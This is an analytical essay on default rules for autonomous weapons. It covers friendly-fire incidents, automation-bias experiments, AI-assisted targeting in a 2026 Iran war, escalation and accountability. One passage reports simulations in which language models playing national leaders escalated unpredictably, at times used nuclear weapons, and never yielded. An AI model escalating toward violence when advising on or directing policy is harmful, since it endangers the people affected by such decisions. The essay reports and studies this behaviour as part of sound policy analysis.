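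Aegis supplied the airliner's correct altitude and code, but people had to work out what they meant. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) therefore slightly overstates the system's role when it says that Aegis correctly identified the airliner and that the crew rejected its output. The ship's large displays did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so someone had to compare successive altitude readings during a gun battle. CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) blames cognitive overload and suggests that better automated processing of the data might have prevented the disaster. It might have, if the crew had believed the result. Whether Aegis would have held its fire in automatic mode depends on how the crew had set it to treat an unidentified aircraft that ignored warnings.

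| Case | Equipment problems | Human problems | Who or what fired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | Wrong classification; probable failure of the jet's identification equipment | Training to trust the system; unsuitable rules | The crew |
| F/A-18, 2003 | False missile track | An order that overlooked the automatic mode | The system |
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | Displays that hid changes in altitude | Misread altitude and identification data | The captain and crew |

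### Whether machines make fewer mistakes

Defenders of autonomy can fairly point out that people often misidentify targets. According to CNAS, misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties that US forces inflicted in Afghanistan, and people made most of those errors. Automated guidance has also greatly reduced the harm from inaccurate weapons. Half of the bombs American aircraft dropped on Germany in the Second World War landed more than 3,300 feet from the aim point, while guided weapons now miss by tens of feet or less.

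The Afghan figure is a share of casualties, though, so it doesn't show how often a machine would have erred in the same situations. Soldiers there often had to decide whether a person was a fighter, which can depend on behaviour and context. Detecting ballistic missiles with a Patriot is much easier. Better guidance doesn't prevent a strike on the wrong building either, because it makes a missile more accurate without correcting the choice of target.

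Two American weapons show how the risk of errors depends on a weapon's surroundings. CAPTOR, a deep-water mine fielded in 1979, waited on the sea floor and released a torpedo when it detected the sound of a hostile submarine. It ignored surface ships, civilians were unlikely to be nearby, and friendly submarines knew where the mines were. The Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System was a small flying weapon that could search 62 square miles for missile launchers. It passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it because officials thought the risk of an unintended engagement was too high, especially over larger areas and longer missions. Both weapons selected objects rather than people, so a rule limiting autonomous weapons to materiel targets would have treated them the same.

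A fair comparison would give people and machines the same tracks and the same time to decide, and count both friendly aircraft shot down and real missiles missed. Missed missiles matter because people also die when operators hesitate, as they did on the frigate Stark in 1987. Neither the Patriot inquiries nor CNAS's casualty figures make this comparison.

### How people respond to a machine's advice

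When a machine chooses the wrong target, a human check helps only if the person notices the mistake. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes that less likely. People can also make the opposite error, algorithm aversion, and reject advice they should have taken.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds per picture to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail. After answering, they usually saw a recommendation from either an AI or a human analyst, which was randomly right or wrong, and could then change their answer. People with the least background in AI switched after the AI's recommendation about 20% of the time, compared with 25% of the time for people with some background and 16% for those with the most. A little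 knowledge of AI may therefore be riskier than none. But some of the switches corrected mistakes, so the percentages measure the AI's influence rather than how often it misled people.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 university-educated members of the public aged 25 or under. They looked at the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials and the public in 9.0%, but those trials include ones in which the advice was right. The researchers used a model to estimate the rates for trials with wrong advice alone, which were about 8% and 18%. Cadets also paid more attention to how well tested the adviser was, switching nearly twice as often when it was described as extensively tested.

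The same study reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, but this figure probably overstates aversion. The cadets' figure is based on 516 trials, almost exactly the total number of easy rounds with AI advice (236 cadets, five rounds each, an AI adviser in 44% of them). It therefore seems to include trials in which cadets were already right, received advice that agreed with them, and had no reason to change their answer.

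*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports a much more alarming result. In the first experiment, 135 people saw eight aerial images for 0.65 seconds each, all marked with an enemy or civilian symbol. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which it had carried. A humanoid robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. When it disagreed, people reversed their identification 58.3% of the time. Their initial answers were right in 72.1% of trials, but accuracy fell to 53.8%, barely above chance, when the robot disagreed.

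The difference between 8% and 58% probably arose largely because West Point cadets could look at the aircraft again, whereas the robot's partners had only an uncertain memory. Those who gave in had also started out less confident. An officer with an ambiguous radar track might be in either position, depending on whether the console shows evidence the officer has time to examine. Holbrook and colleagues say they did not set out to model military targeting.

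*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, came closer to military practice by running two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of a real targeting system. According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), participants tended to distrust the algorithm, especially when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky explains that participants approved more strikes when the information came from human intelligence officers, and that more detailed information removed the difference. Shereshevsky also warns against relying too heavily on one study. Being warier of a machine than of a colleague doesn't mean that someone will spot the machine's mistakes, and participants may have been more careful because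 they knew researchers were watching.

These results cast doubt on the unqualified claim in ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) that supervision by a human "on the loop" collapses under realistic conditions. People sometimes defer far too much and sometimes too little. But none of the experiments reproduces the task the Patriot crews failed at, which was to watch a usually reliable system for hours and then stop it within seconds. In the aircraft and robot experiments, participants gave their own answer first and could change it after seeing the advice. In the Israeli study, they decided whether to approve a strike. Nobody had to interrupt a system that was about to fire by itself. Testing the software alone would not fill this gap. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) points out that companies' tests in controlled settings reveal little about how people use AI under time pressure and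 within a chain of command.

### Approving a thousand targets in a day

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 raised the same problem on a larger scale. The US military used Maven, Palantir software that combines intelligence and helps staff identify targets. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds on average.

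Reviewers may have had much longer than 86 seconds to judge each target. Twenty teams working in parallel would have had nearly half an hour for each, and planners may have approved many fixed targets before the war. Global Security Review's *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle* insists that analysts verify the intelligence, lawyers review it and commanders make the final decision. It would be more useful to know how many hours of competent checking each target received.

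Staff numbers give a rough idea of how far the time spent on each target can fall. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which an American corps with Maven and 20 people matched a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000. If 2,000 people each work 12 hours on a shared list of 1,000 targets, they can spend an average of 24 staff hours on each target, compared with about 14 minutes for a staff of 20. The headquarters in the Iran war may have had many more than 20 people, and software can do in seconds some of what the old staff did by hand. But part of the old staff's work was noticing when something looked wrong, and the new staff still has to do that.

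A similar dispute concerns Lavender, a system Israel used in Gaza to identify suspected fighters. *Black Box Warfare*, as quoted by a reader on Schneier on Security, refers to reports that operators approved its suggestions in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of decisions within seconds were probably wrong, and that the controversial results reflected the levels of confidence Israeli commanders were willing to accept. If so, slowing operators down would have changed little, because the commanders had already decided how much doubt to tolerate.

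A system can also shape a decision before the person sees it. War on the Rocks (2026) describes a "triage trap" in which AI narrows the options so early that the commander doesn't know there was a choice. An approval log would then record a careful decision, even though the better alternatives were missing from the list the commander saw.

Shereshevsky worries more about volume than about mistakes. The law permits attacks on military targets but does not require them, and armies have always left many alone, partly because they could not find or strike them all. A human process might produce 100 lawful targets in a year, while an AI system might produce 50 a day. Even if every strike were legal, the total destruction could be far greater. Shereshevsky says this argument is theoretical, and it remains unclear whether armies deeply hostile to each other would show more restraint without the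 software.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, American missiles hit a primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a newsletter article hostile to the Trump administration, says that two Tomahawk cruise missiles killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. A United Nations mission counted 157 dead and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

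The causes are less certain. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. Bloomberg's sources, officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review, blamed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon opened an inquiry in March but had not published the findings by 26 November. It also delayed a related intelligence review, according to CNN reporting cited in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Without those documents, outsiders cannot tell whether the software misprocessed good data, reproduced an old error, or gave a warning that people ignored.

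Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, as Outlook India reports in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired American general, believes that a human made the final decision. Even if both are right, the approval still failed. A reviewer who sees only a recommendation and an old photograph cannot tell that the building is a school, even with more time. The reviewer needs a recent image or a second source, and the authority to delay the strike until it arrives.

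A Tomahawk flies to a target that people have selected, so a default limiting every weapon to semi-autonomous operation would have allowed the Minab school strike. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites a Ukrainian drone developer who saw the strike as a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. The strike is therefore poor evidence about weapons that select their own targets, but better evidence that requiring a human decision may protect civilians very little when staff are few, data are old and targets are many.

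### How two fast systems could escalate

An accident like the F/A-18 shootdown ends when the missile hits. But if the other side also has weapons that respond automatically, the first mistake may set off a series of attacks.

Suppose two fleets are close together in a crisis, and one fleet's system mistakes a patrol drone for an attack and shoots it down. The other fleet's system has orders to strike back at whatever fired, and the first fleet's system treats that strike as a real attack. If each response takes 5 seconds and commanders need two minutes to understand the exchange and stop it, there is time for 24 responses. The outcome depends on how many new shots each shot provokes. If the average is 0.8, the exchange soon dies out, but if it is 1.2, the 24th response alone contains about 80 shots.

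The average depends heavily on what the weapons may attack. A gun that fires only at incoming missiles gives the other side nothing new to avenge, so the average stays close to zero. A system that responds by destroying the launcher, the radar or a crewed aircraft gives the other side a reason to retaliate. This second system is far more likely to start a spiral, even if both are equally fast and attack only materiel targets.

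Something similar has happened in financial markets. On 6 May 2010, automated trading helped drive American share prices down by several per cent within minutes. Prices began to recover after an exchange's safeguard paused trading in a key futures contract for five seconds, but opposing armed forces have no shared mechanism that can pause them both.

The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, looked for this effect in a war game that Wong and colleagues describe in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). Human players directed the forces of the United States, China, Japan, South Korea and North Korea in a future crisis in which autonomous systems were common. The speed of those systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. Players also changed the autonomy settings of their systems to show resolve, which suggests that leaders might loosen control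 in a crisis, when doing so is most dangerous. The game shows that such a spiral is plausible, but not how likely it is, because it was a single game and its designers had to assume how the future machines would behave.

Some evidence points the other way. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) found that war game players reacted with more restraint to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft. Replacing crews with machines might therefore give leaders a reason not to retaliate. However, the drones were remotely piloted, and the players had time to choose a response, time that automatic retaliation would take away. The stakes are highest between nuclear powers. A War on the Rocks article argues that adding AI to a nuclear crisis makes it easier to blunder into war, and that no bargaining advantage is likely to be worth that risk.

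Researchers have also had language models play the leaders. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues had five models each play all eight countries in a simulated world. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) set three newer models against one another in simulated nuclear crises. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance, and no model gave in, although some reduced the level of violence.

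These games give leaders reason to be careful about taking a language model's advice in a crisis, but they provide very little evidence about weapon release. The models chose national policies from written descriptions, while a ship's defensive system classifies radar tracks and follows engagement rules that its crew has set. The models also took turns, so neither side could gain or lose by being faster. A better test would connect the actual engagement software of two opposing forces in a simulation, feed one of them a false track like the one in 2003, and count the shots fired before a real commander stopped them.

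## Choosing between a restrictive and a permissive default

Governments have to choose a default before anyone knows how often autonomous weapons would make mistakes or set off escalating attacks. Under a restrictive default, a navy must show that it needs a new weapon and can use it safely, while under a permissive one, critics must show that the weapon is unlawful or too dangerous.

### Who has to prove what

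Supporters of restriction often appeal to the precautionary principle, the idea that people should act against a serious danger before science has confirmed it. In *Making the Case* (2016), the advocacy group Human Rights Watch applies the principle to fully autonomous weapons. It takes its wording from the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, which says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Human Rights Watch argues that the weapons fit this description because they could seriously harm civilians, they would be hard to eliminate once armies had them, and nobody can prove whether engineers will make them safe. It also argues that a treaty would cost little compared with the harm it might prevent.

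The claim about cost is the weakest of these because it counts only the expense of negotiating and carrying out the treaty. It omits losses the rule could cause, such as a ship that sinks because its crew could not fire fast enough.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes a similar point about precaution in general in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003). He criticises the strong form of the principle, which puts the burden of proof on whoever creates a risk and demands regulation even if nobody can show that significant harm is likely. Since every option creates some risk, including doing nothing, the strong form forbids them all. For example, a navy might shoot down an airliner if it fields an automatic gun, or lose a ship to a missile if it doesn't.

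In an article for the Cato Institute, Sunstein contrasts this with a weak form, which covers only serious or irreversible damage and does not reverse the burden of proof. The Rio wording takes the weak form. It gives governments a reason to act before the evidence is complete, but it does not show that they should choose a total ban over a default with exceptions.

*Burden of Proof in the Autonomous Weapons Debate* (Zając, 2024) divides the burden between the two sides. Supporters of autonomous weapons must prove that each design can comply with the law of armed conflict, in tests that realistically reproduce how and where it will operate. Zając expects many designs to fail, especially those built with machine learning, and thinks it possible that none will pass for a while. On every other objection, Zając puts the burden on those who want a ban, because governments have a duty to defend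 their citizens, and telling Ukraine, Taiwan or South Korea to give up a useful weapon puts people there at risk.

A government's duty to protect its citizens doesn't clearly favour a permissive default. Citizens also die in wars that begin by accident, so the government has to consider escalation as well as incoming missiles. Zając accepts that a threat to nuclear stability would be a serious objection, but argues that a universal ban is unnecessary because only certain autonomous weapons pose one. A restrictive default is compatible with this argument, since officials can refuse the weapons that pose this threat and grant exceptions for others.

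### Whether existing law is enough

Russia has long held that autonomous weapons require no new law. *Stepping back from the brink* (Sauer, 2021) quotes Russia's claim in a 2019 working paper that "faithful implementation of the existing international legal norms" can address the concerns. The US government has preferred voluntary measures. In 2016 it proposed that the CCW's parties write a non-binding guide to weapons reviews, in which states check whether a new weapon would be lawful. Horowitz argues that such reviews already cover the problem in the United States, since an autonomous weapon that nobody could use lawfully would fail.

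Human Rights Watch has less faith in reviews. When it wrote in 2016, fewer than 30 states were known to have a national review process. No state was known to have disclosed a review that rejected a proposed weapon, or to have stopped developing a weapon because it failed a review. That record gives other states little reason to rely on reviews, though it doesn't prove that they are useless, because governments keep them secret and designers may drop unlawful ideas early.

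States can also agree on the general rules but disagree about what those rules require, as the UN and the ICRC said in a joint 2023 appeal, according to Global Issues' *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems* (2023). The ICRC says existing law already prohibits some autonomous weapons but does not "hold all the answers".

Governments are likely to disagree about which targets to allow. The ICRC distinguishes objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, radars and warships, from objects that become military objectives through their purpose or use. A target profile can describe a warship, but a lorry has the same shape whether it is carrying shells or flour. Two governments could therefore both accept the duty of distinction and still disagree about whether an autonomous weapon may attack lorries.

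Existing humanitarian law also leaves out much of the escalation problem. A mistaken shot at a rival's patrol ship might start a war without harming any civilians, so a government worried about escalation needs a separate rule even if it thinks the law on civilians is adequate. A military rule would not cover the police. In *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), Human Rights Watch expects law enforcement to use autonomous weapons too, and points out that human rights law applies in peacetime as well as in war.

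Anderson and Waxman, in *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems*, propose that codes of conduct should develop gradually from existing law, so that states can learn from experience before fixing the details. Human Rights Watch fears that the weapons would already be in service by the time states agreed on anything.

### How far anyone can predict the weapons

The ICRC wants a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons whose behaviour and effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain. It worries particularly about machine learning that lets a weapon's behaviour change after activation. It also thinks commanders can judge all of a weapon's possible strikes in advance only under strict limits. Human Rights Watch adds that parts of a large program may interact in ways nobody has tested, and armies might discover this only after the weapon has killed civilians or their own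 troops.

In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon group that drafted the 2012 US directive, measures the danger by how much damage a weapon could do before a person regains control. He points out that a software fault can spread further than one soldier's misreading of a situation, because every weapon running the same faulty software may make the same mistake at once.

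Zając answers with an example where prediction seems easy. Uncrewed fighters patrol airspace closed to civilian traffic and attack any aircraft that is not friendly. Every target is military, and at long range a pilot can surrender only by bailing out, so Zając sees no reason to expect violations of the law. Horowitz similarly thinks autonomous weapons are easiest to justify in "cleaner" surroundings and against ships or aircraft. An autonomous tank would be much harder to test and would probably need extensive human oversight.

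Human Rights Watch replies that one can describe a harmless use for almost any weapon. Defenders of cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over an area, used to say that armies could lawfully fire them at an isolated target in a desert. Armed forces then used them widely in populated areas, including in Iraq in 2003 and Lebanon in 2006.

Zając's fighters are a counterexample to the claim that no autonomous weapon could comply with the law. But the cluster munitions show that a weapon's compliance in one place does little to prevent its use elsewhere. An exception should therefore cover the fighters only in closed airspace, where friendly aircraft would still be at risk, as the Patriot shootdowns showed.

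### Whether states can undo a wrong choice

Human Rights Watch argues that governments find it hard to abandon a technology after investing heavily in it, particularly if their rivals have it too. The ICRC also warns that current patterns of use "may become difficult to reverse". It says that some of the most effective bans came before a weapon was in wide use, such as those on certain exploding bullets in 1868 and, more recently, on blinding lasers.

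However, states can tighten a rule on weapons that armies already use, but people are hurt in the meantime. According to the ICRC, states first restricted anti-personnel landmines and later prohibited them.

A government that finds a restrictive default too strict can grant an exception. Tightening a permissive default is harder, because the government has to retire weapons and retrain crews, and it may want its rivals to do the same first. This is a good argument for restriction, but it has limits. An exception comes too late for a crew lost while the government waited, and a navy with no experience of autonomous weapons may need years to catch up.

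The two sides might compromise on research. In The New Republic's *Armed Robots*, Anderson and Waxman call it "especially pernicious" to ban research before anyone knows what benefits it might bring. A restrictive default can apply to fielding and use alone, and the US directive already leaves research, prototyping and experimentation unregulated. Human Rights Watch wants to prohibit development as well, because a finished weapon would be tempting to use in a crisis. Allowing research makes it easier to depart from the default, whether for good reasons or bad.

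### What restriction costs

The most direct argument for a permissive default is that more people die when weapons are slower. Zając expects autonomous weapons eventually to be faster, cheaper and more accurate than people, but admits that their military value is still somewhat speculative. Some supporters also expect them to spare civilians. Anderson and Waxman think it would be morally wrong not to seek any reduction in harm that automation can bring. The roboticist Ronald Arkin suggested in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) that a robot could hold its fire where a frightened soldier would shoot, because it does not need to protect itself.

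Human Rights Watch answers that semi-autonomous weapons can use comparable sensors and also keep soldiers out of danger. This is largely right, because a restrictive default limits who selects the target and doesn't affect the quality of the sensors. Better sensors therefore count against the default only if they reduce harm more when the machine also selects the target. Arkin's robot might not need to select its own targets either, since a remote operator is also out of danger and can wait.

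The reply is weaker when there is no time for a person to decide. Human Rights Watch says that "automatic" systems can stop missiles as effectively as fully autonomous ones and more predictably. But a Phalanx gun in automatic mode is an autonomous weapon under the US definition, so this reply amounts to accepting an exception to a semi-autonomous default for missile defence.

Opponents of restriction also doubt that rivals would obey it. The Heritage Foundation's *Why the Effort to Ban "Killer Robots" in Warfare Is Misguided* argues that a ban is unachievable and that unethical governments and armed groups would misuse the technology anyway. Zając notes that terrorism and state oppression are already illegal, so another treaty would do little to stop them. Human Rights Watch, however, hopes that stigma would influence even states outside the treaty, and expects any military advantage to be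 brief because the technology would spread.

A rival's weapons strengthen the case for an exception mainly when autonomous weapons would counter them. Automatic guns, for example, may be the best defense against a swarm of autonomous drones. But building a weapon that hunts soldiers does not protect anyone from a rival's weapon of the same kind, although the threat of retaliation might deter the rival from using it.

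### A rule for comparing the losses

In *The Precautionary Principle as a Basis for Decision Making*, Sunstein (2005) recommends balancing costs against benefits instead of relying on precaution. For weapon autonomy, this means comparing the losses from a slower response with the harm from extra wrongful engagements and escalation.

Take 100 engagements. Suppose autonomy saves s assets, such as ships or radars, that would otherwise be lost at a cost of a each. It also adds w wrongful engagements at a cost of c each, and it raises the probability of a war costing K by x. Restriction is better when

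wc + xK > sa

In an illustrative case, autonomy saves 3 assets worth 1 unit each and adds 1 wrongful engagement that does 2 units of harm. Before counting the risk of war, autonomy has a net benefit of 1 unit. If a war would do 1,000 units of harm, restriction is better when the probability that autonomy causes one exceeds 1 in 1,000. That is a very small risk, about 1 in 100,000 per engagement.

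The threshold is sensitive to the other numbers, as the table shows.

| Change to the example | Autonomy's net gain before war risk | Restriction wins when |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | x exceeds 1 in 1,000 |
| Autonomy saves 10 assets | 8 | x exceeds 8 in 1,000 |
| A war costs 10,000 | 1 | x exceeds 1 in 10,000 |
| A wrongful engagement costs 3 | 0 | x is above zero |
| Autonomy adds 2 wrongful engagements | −1 | always, unless autonomy makes war less likely |

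The number of real attacks matters too. A requirement for human approval would probably have prevented one of the Patriots' 11 engagements in 2003, the F/A-18 shootdown, or about 9 per 100. If each wrongful engagement counts as much as losing two assets, automatic fire would have had to save more than 18 assets per 100 engagements to be justified, even with no risk of war. Had Iraq fired 900 missiles, the same mistake would have added only about 0.1 wrongful engagements per 100, and saving a single asset per 100 engagements would easily have outweighed that. An exception for the same weapon in the same mode can therefore be justified during a heavy missile attack but not in a quiet week.

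Measuring every outcome on one scale takes moral judgement. An airliner with 290 people on board and an empty drone are both wrongful targets, but nobody would consider hitting them equally bad. Officials should decide how to weigh each outcome before they know which default those weights will support.

In this rule, x should be the risk of war with an automatic weapon minus the risk with a slower defence. An automatic weapon might start a war by shooting down a rival's aircraft, but a slower defence might also lead to one by letting a missile sink a warship, so x could be negative. Sauer judges this same balance without numbers, concluding that the strategic and ethical risks of unrestricted autonomy outweigh its military benefits.

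### Why nobody can measure the risk of war

A navy can use trials and past combat to roughly estimate the assets saved and the wrongful engagements added. The risk of war is much harder to estimate because war is so rare. To be 95% confident that x was below 1 in 1,000, a navy would need to see about 3,000 batches of 100 engagements without a war, or 300,000 engagements in all.

Even that record would prove little if most of the engagements were against an opponent like the Houthis, because the danger is greatest in a crisis between two well-armed states. Each side's risk then depends on the other's software and standing orders, which are secret, so war game designers have to guess what they are.

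When no one can measure x, whoever has the burden of proof loses, so the seemingly procedural question of who bears it decides the outcome. If the navy has to show that x is below 1 in 1,000, as the strong form of precaution would require, it will fail and the restriction will be permanent. If critics have to show that x is above 1 in 1,000, they will fail too, and the weapon will go into service.

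The weak form of precaution avoids this trap by keeping measures in proportion to an uncertain danger, and calculating the expected loss often gives a similar answer. Suppose officials think x is equally likely to be 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100. The average is about 5 in 1,000, so the expected loss from war is about 5. The calculation favors restriction, despite a 50% chance that autonomy is the better choice, because the higher estimate accounts for nearly all of the average.

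That result depends on treating 1 in 100 as a realistic probability. If the two possibilities were 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 2,000, the expected loss from war would be only about 0.26, and the comparison would favour autonomy. Supporters of a permissive default can also point to a small probability that slow defences will lose a war. Once each side can include a catastrophe in the calculation, the result mostly reflects which catastrophe people find easier to imagine.

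The sum is more useful for comparing particular weapons than for judging autonomy as a whole. For a gun that fires only at incoming missiles, x is probably close to zero, and the decision depends on quantities that trials can estimate. For a system that automatically strikes back at launchers or crewed aircraft, x is much larger and more uncertain. This difference supports a restrictive default with an exception for close defence much more than it supports banning both systems or generally permitting both.

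### Who is responsible for a wrongful strike

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that a just war requires someone who can fairly be held responsible for each death. If an autonomous weapon commits what would otherwise be a war crime, the programmer did not choose the target, the commander could not foresee the choice, and punishing the machine would be meaningless. Sparrow therefore concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

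Human Rights Watch makes the legal version of this argument. A crime usually requires a guilty state of mind as well as an act, and a machine has no such state. A commander who intended no crime would not be directly guilty. Commanders can also be liable for subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about them, but a machine's malfunction may not count as a crime, and the commander may have had no reason to expect it. Victims could sue for compensation, but the government and its contractors would often have legal immunity.

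Horowitz replies that a person always authorises the use of force and remains accountable for it. The ICRC agrees that legal responsibility stays with people, but draws stricter conclusions about how they may use the weapons. Even if a policy makes a commander responsible, a court may be unable to convict them, because someone who used a well-tested weapon as instructed may have committed no crime, even if the result was terrible.

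People already cause wrongful deaths in war without committing a crime, as when a crew honestly misidentifies an aircraft. Some critics quoted by Human Rights Watch therefore think it would be a mistake to give up a reduction in deaths just to ensure there is always a human to blame. This argument is persuasive if the reduction is real and nobody could achieve it with a person in charge. But accountability also has a practical use, because commanders who expect to answer for a weapon's mistakes have a reason to be careful with it.

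A restrictive default would close part of the accountability gap. If an officer activates an autonomous weapon without an exception, investigators need to prove only that the officer broke the rule, not that anyone foresaw the particular strike. If the officer has an exception, investigators again have to prove that someone foresaw the strike, but the exception can at least name who approved the weapon, who set its limits and who switched it on.

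### Whether a machine may decide to kill a person

Many opponents of autonomous weapons would reject their use against people even if the weapons made fewer mistakes than soldiers and carried no risk of escalation. Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, wrote that letting machines decide when to use force against humans would "reduce those humans to objects" (quoted in Human Rights Watch, 2024). He also held that if such weapons were morally unacceptable, no level of technical competence could justify using them.

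This objection is to the comparison itself, so it does not depend on the sum. Most people would not allow a hospital to kill one patient for organs that could save three. Similarly, if people have a right not to be killed on a machine's decision, saving 3 assets or 30 does not cancel that right. Asaro (2012) also bases the case for a ban on human rights and humanitarian principles. In August 2026 the heads of the UN and the ICRC warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", according to The Brussels Times' *UN and ICRC issue an urgent appeal on autonomous weapons* (2026).

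Zając thinks arguments from dignity fail to identify the duty an autonomous weapon would violate. Soldiers who follow the law already respect an enemy's worth as far as they can while that enemy is trying to kill them, and showing extra mercy would put other people in danger. Zając also says objections strong enough to outweigh national defence should rest on universally accepted values. Human Rights Watch cites a 2015 survey in which 56% of 1,002 people from 54 countries opposed developing and using these weapons, which is a majority but far from universal agreement.

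Opponents can partly answer this by pointing to the human ability to hold back. The law permits soldiers to kill many people they have no pressing need to kill. For example, a soldier asleep far behind the front may be a lawful target, even though sparing that soldier may endanger few others. Human Rights Watch argues that compassion and a natural reluctance to kill restrain people in such cases, and that troops may refuse to fire on their own population. A machine would need an instruction to hold back, and an abusive leader would not give it one. But soldiers also kill out of fear and anger, and a gunner shelling a distant trench does not consider each person in it. The opponents' argument is most convincing where a person would have looked at the target and could have decided not to shoot.

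People who disagree about dignity can still agree on a rule. In a 2019 policy roadmap, Arkin, Scharre, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and others proposed a renewable five-year moratorium on autonomous weapons aimed at people, but not on those aimed at vehicles and other materiel. Zając reports that the roadmap attracted little attention. Human Rights Watch, which demanded an absolute ban in 2016, now belongs to a campaign for a treaty to "prohibit and restrict" the weapons, according to its *Killer Robots*. The ICRC also wants to completely ban weapons that target people and limit the rest. If the moral objection is right, a restrictive default should allow no exceptions for weapons that target people, however urgent the military need.

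Crewed vehicles are the hardest case for such a rule. A weapon that recognises the shape of a bomber has a materiel target, but it may kill everyone on board. Zając's closed airspace protects civilians but not enemy pilots. If the reason for the prohibition is that a machine should not decide that a person will die, it should cover crewed aircraft, tanks and ships. If the reason is that a person should not be reduced to a target profile, attacks on these vehicles may be acceptable, because the profile describes the vehicle. An exception for "materiel targets" is consistent only with the second reason unless its drafters limit it to uncrewed targets.

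## Writing the default rule

A one-line default might read "no weapon may select its own targets without an exception". An officer reading it would not know whether it covers a gun with its automatic mode switched off, or how long a selection stays valid once the target starts to move. If the drafters leave these points undefined, crews will decide them during a battle.

### Capability, mode or single attack

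A rule can apply to a weapon's capabilities, to the mode its crew is using, or to a particular attack. A rule on capabilities covers the Phalanx gun at all times because the gun has an automatic mode. A rule on modes covers it only while that mode is on. Under a rule on attacks, coverage depends on whether a person chose the target of each burst.

The GGE's September 2026 report describes lethal autonomous weapon systems by their capability. The description, quoted in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), covers "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life" and "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Before the group adopted the report, its Chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, stated for the record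 that only capability counts, according to a United Nations transcript. He said the group had considered but not adopted proposals based on a weapon's purpose or primary function.

On that reading, the condition about loss of life excludes very little. Navies bought the Phalanx to stop missiles, but the description appears to cover it because it could also shoot down a crewed aircraft. The description would also cover an interceptor drone that can ram helicopters as well as other drones.

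Such a wide description does little harm in the GGE's report, where it only determines which weapons need certain safeguards, but it would be a poor basis for a restrictive default. A navy would need an exception to fire a Phalanx even with a sailor approving every burst, because the gun also has an autonomous mode. A rule that restricts autonomous modes instead of whole weapons avoids this, but officials then have to know which mode a weapon was in, and software can switch modes.

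The US definition is less clear about whether a weapon must be authorized to act autonomously or only capable of it. It covers a weapon that "can" select and engage targets, so capability alone seems to be enough, but Just Security reads it as covering weapons "able and authorized" to do so. Anduril's Altius drone is autonomous on the literal reading, but semi-autonomous on Just Security's reading as long as its operators make the final decision on each target.

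A drafter can prohibit attacks in which a weapon chooses the target, and require testing for any weapon capable of choosing one. Officers can then have such a weapon without breaking the rule, as long as they do not let it choose a target, and engineers still know in advance which designs they must submit for testing. Officers and their lawyers would also find the prohibition familiar, because humanitarian law already applies distinction, proportionality and precaution to each attack.

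### The act that needs a person

The rule could require a person to choose the target, to approve the shot, or to be able to stop it. Requiring all three would ban many ordinary weapons. Operators cannot recall some homing missiles after launch, and a crew that approves six missile tracks with one order has not approved each shot. Requiring only the power to stop an attack would be too weak, because the Patriot crews of 2003 had that power in automatic mode and one of their missiles still killed an F/A-18 pilot.

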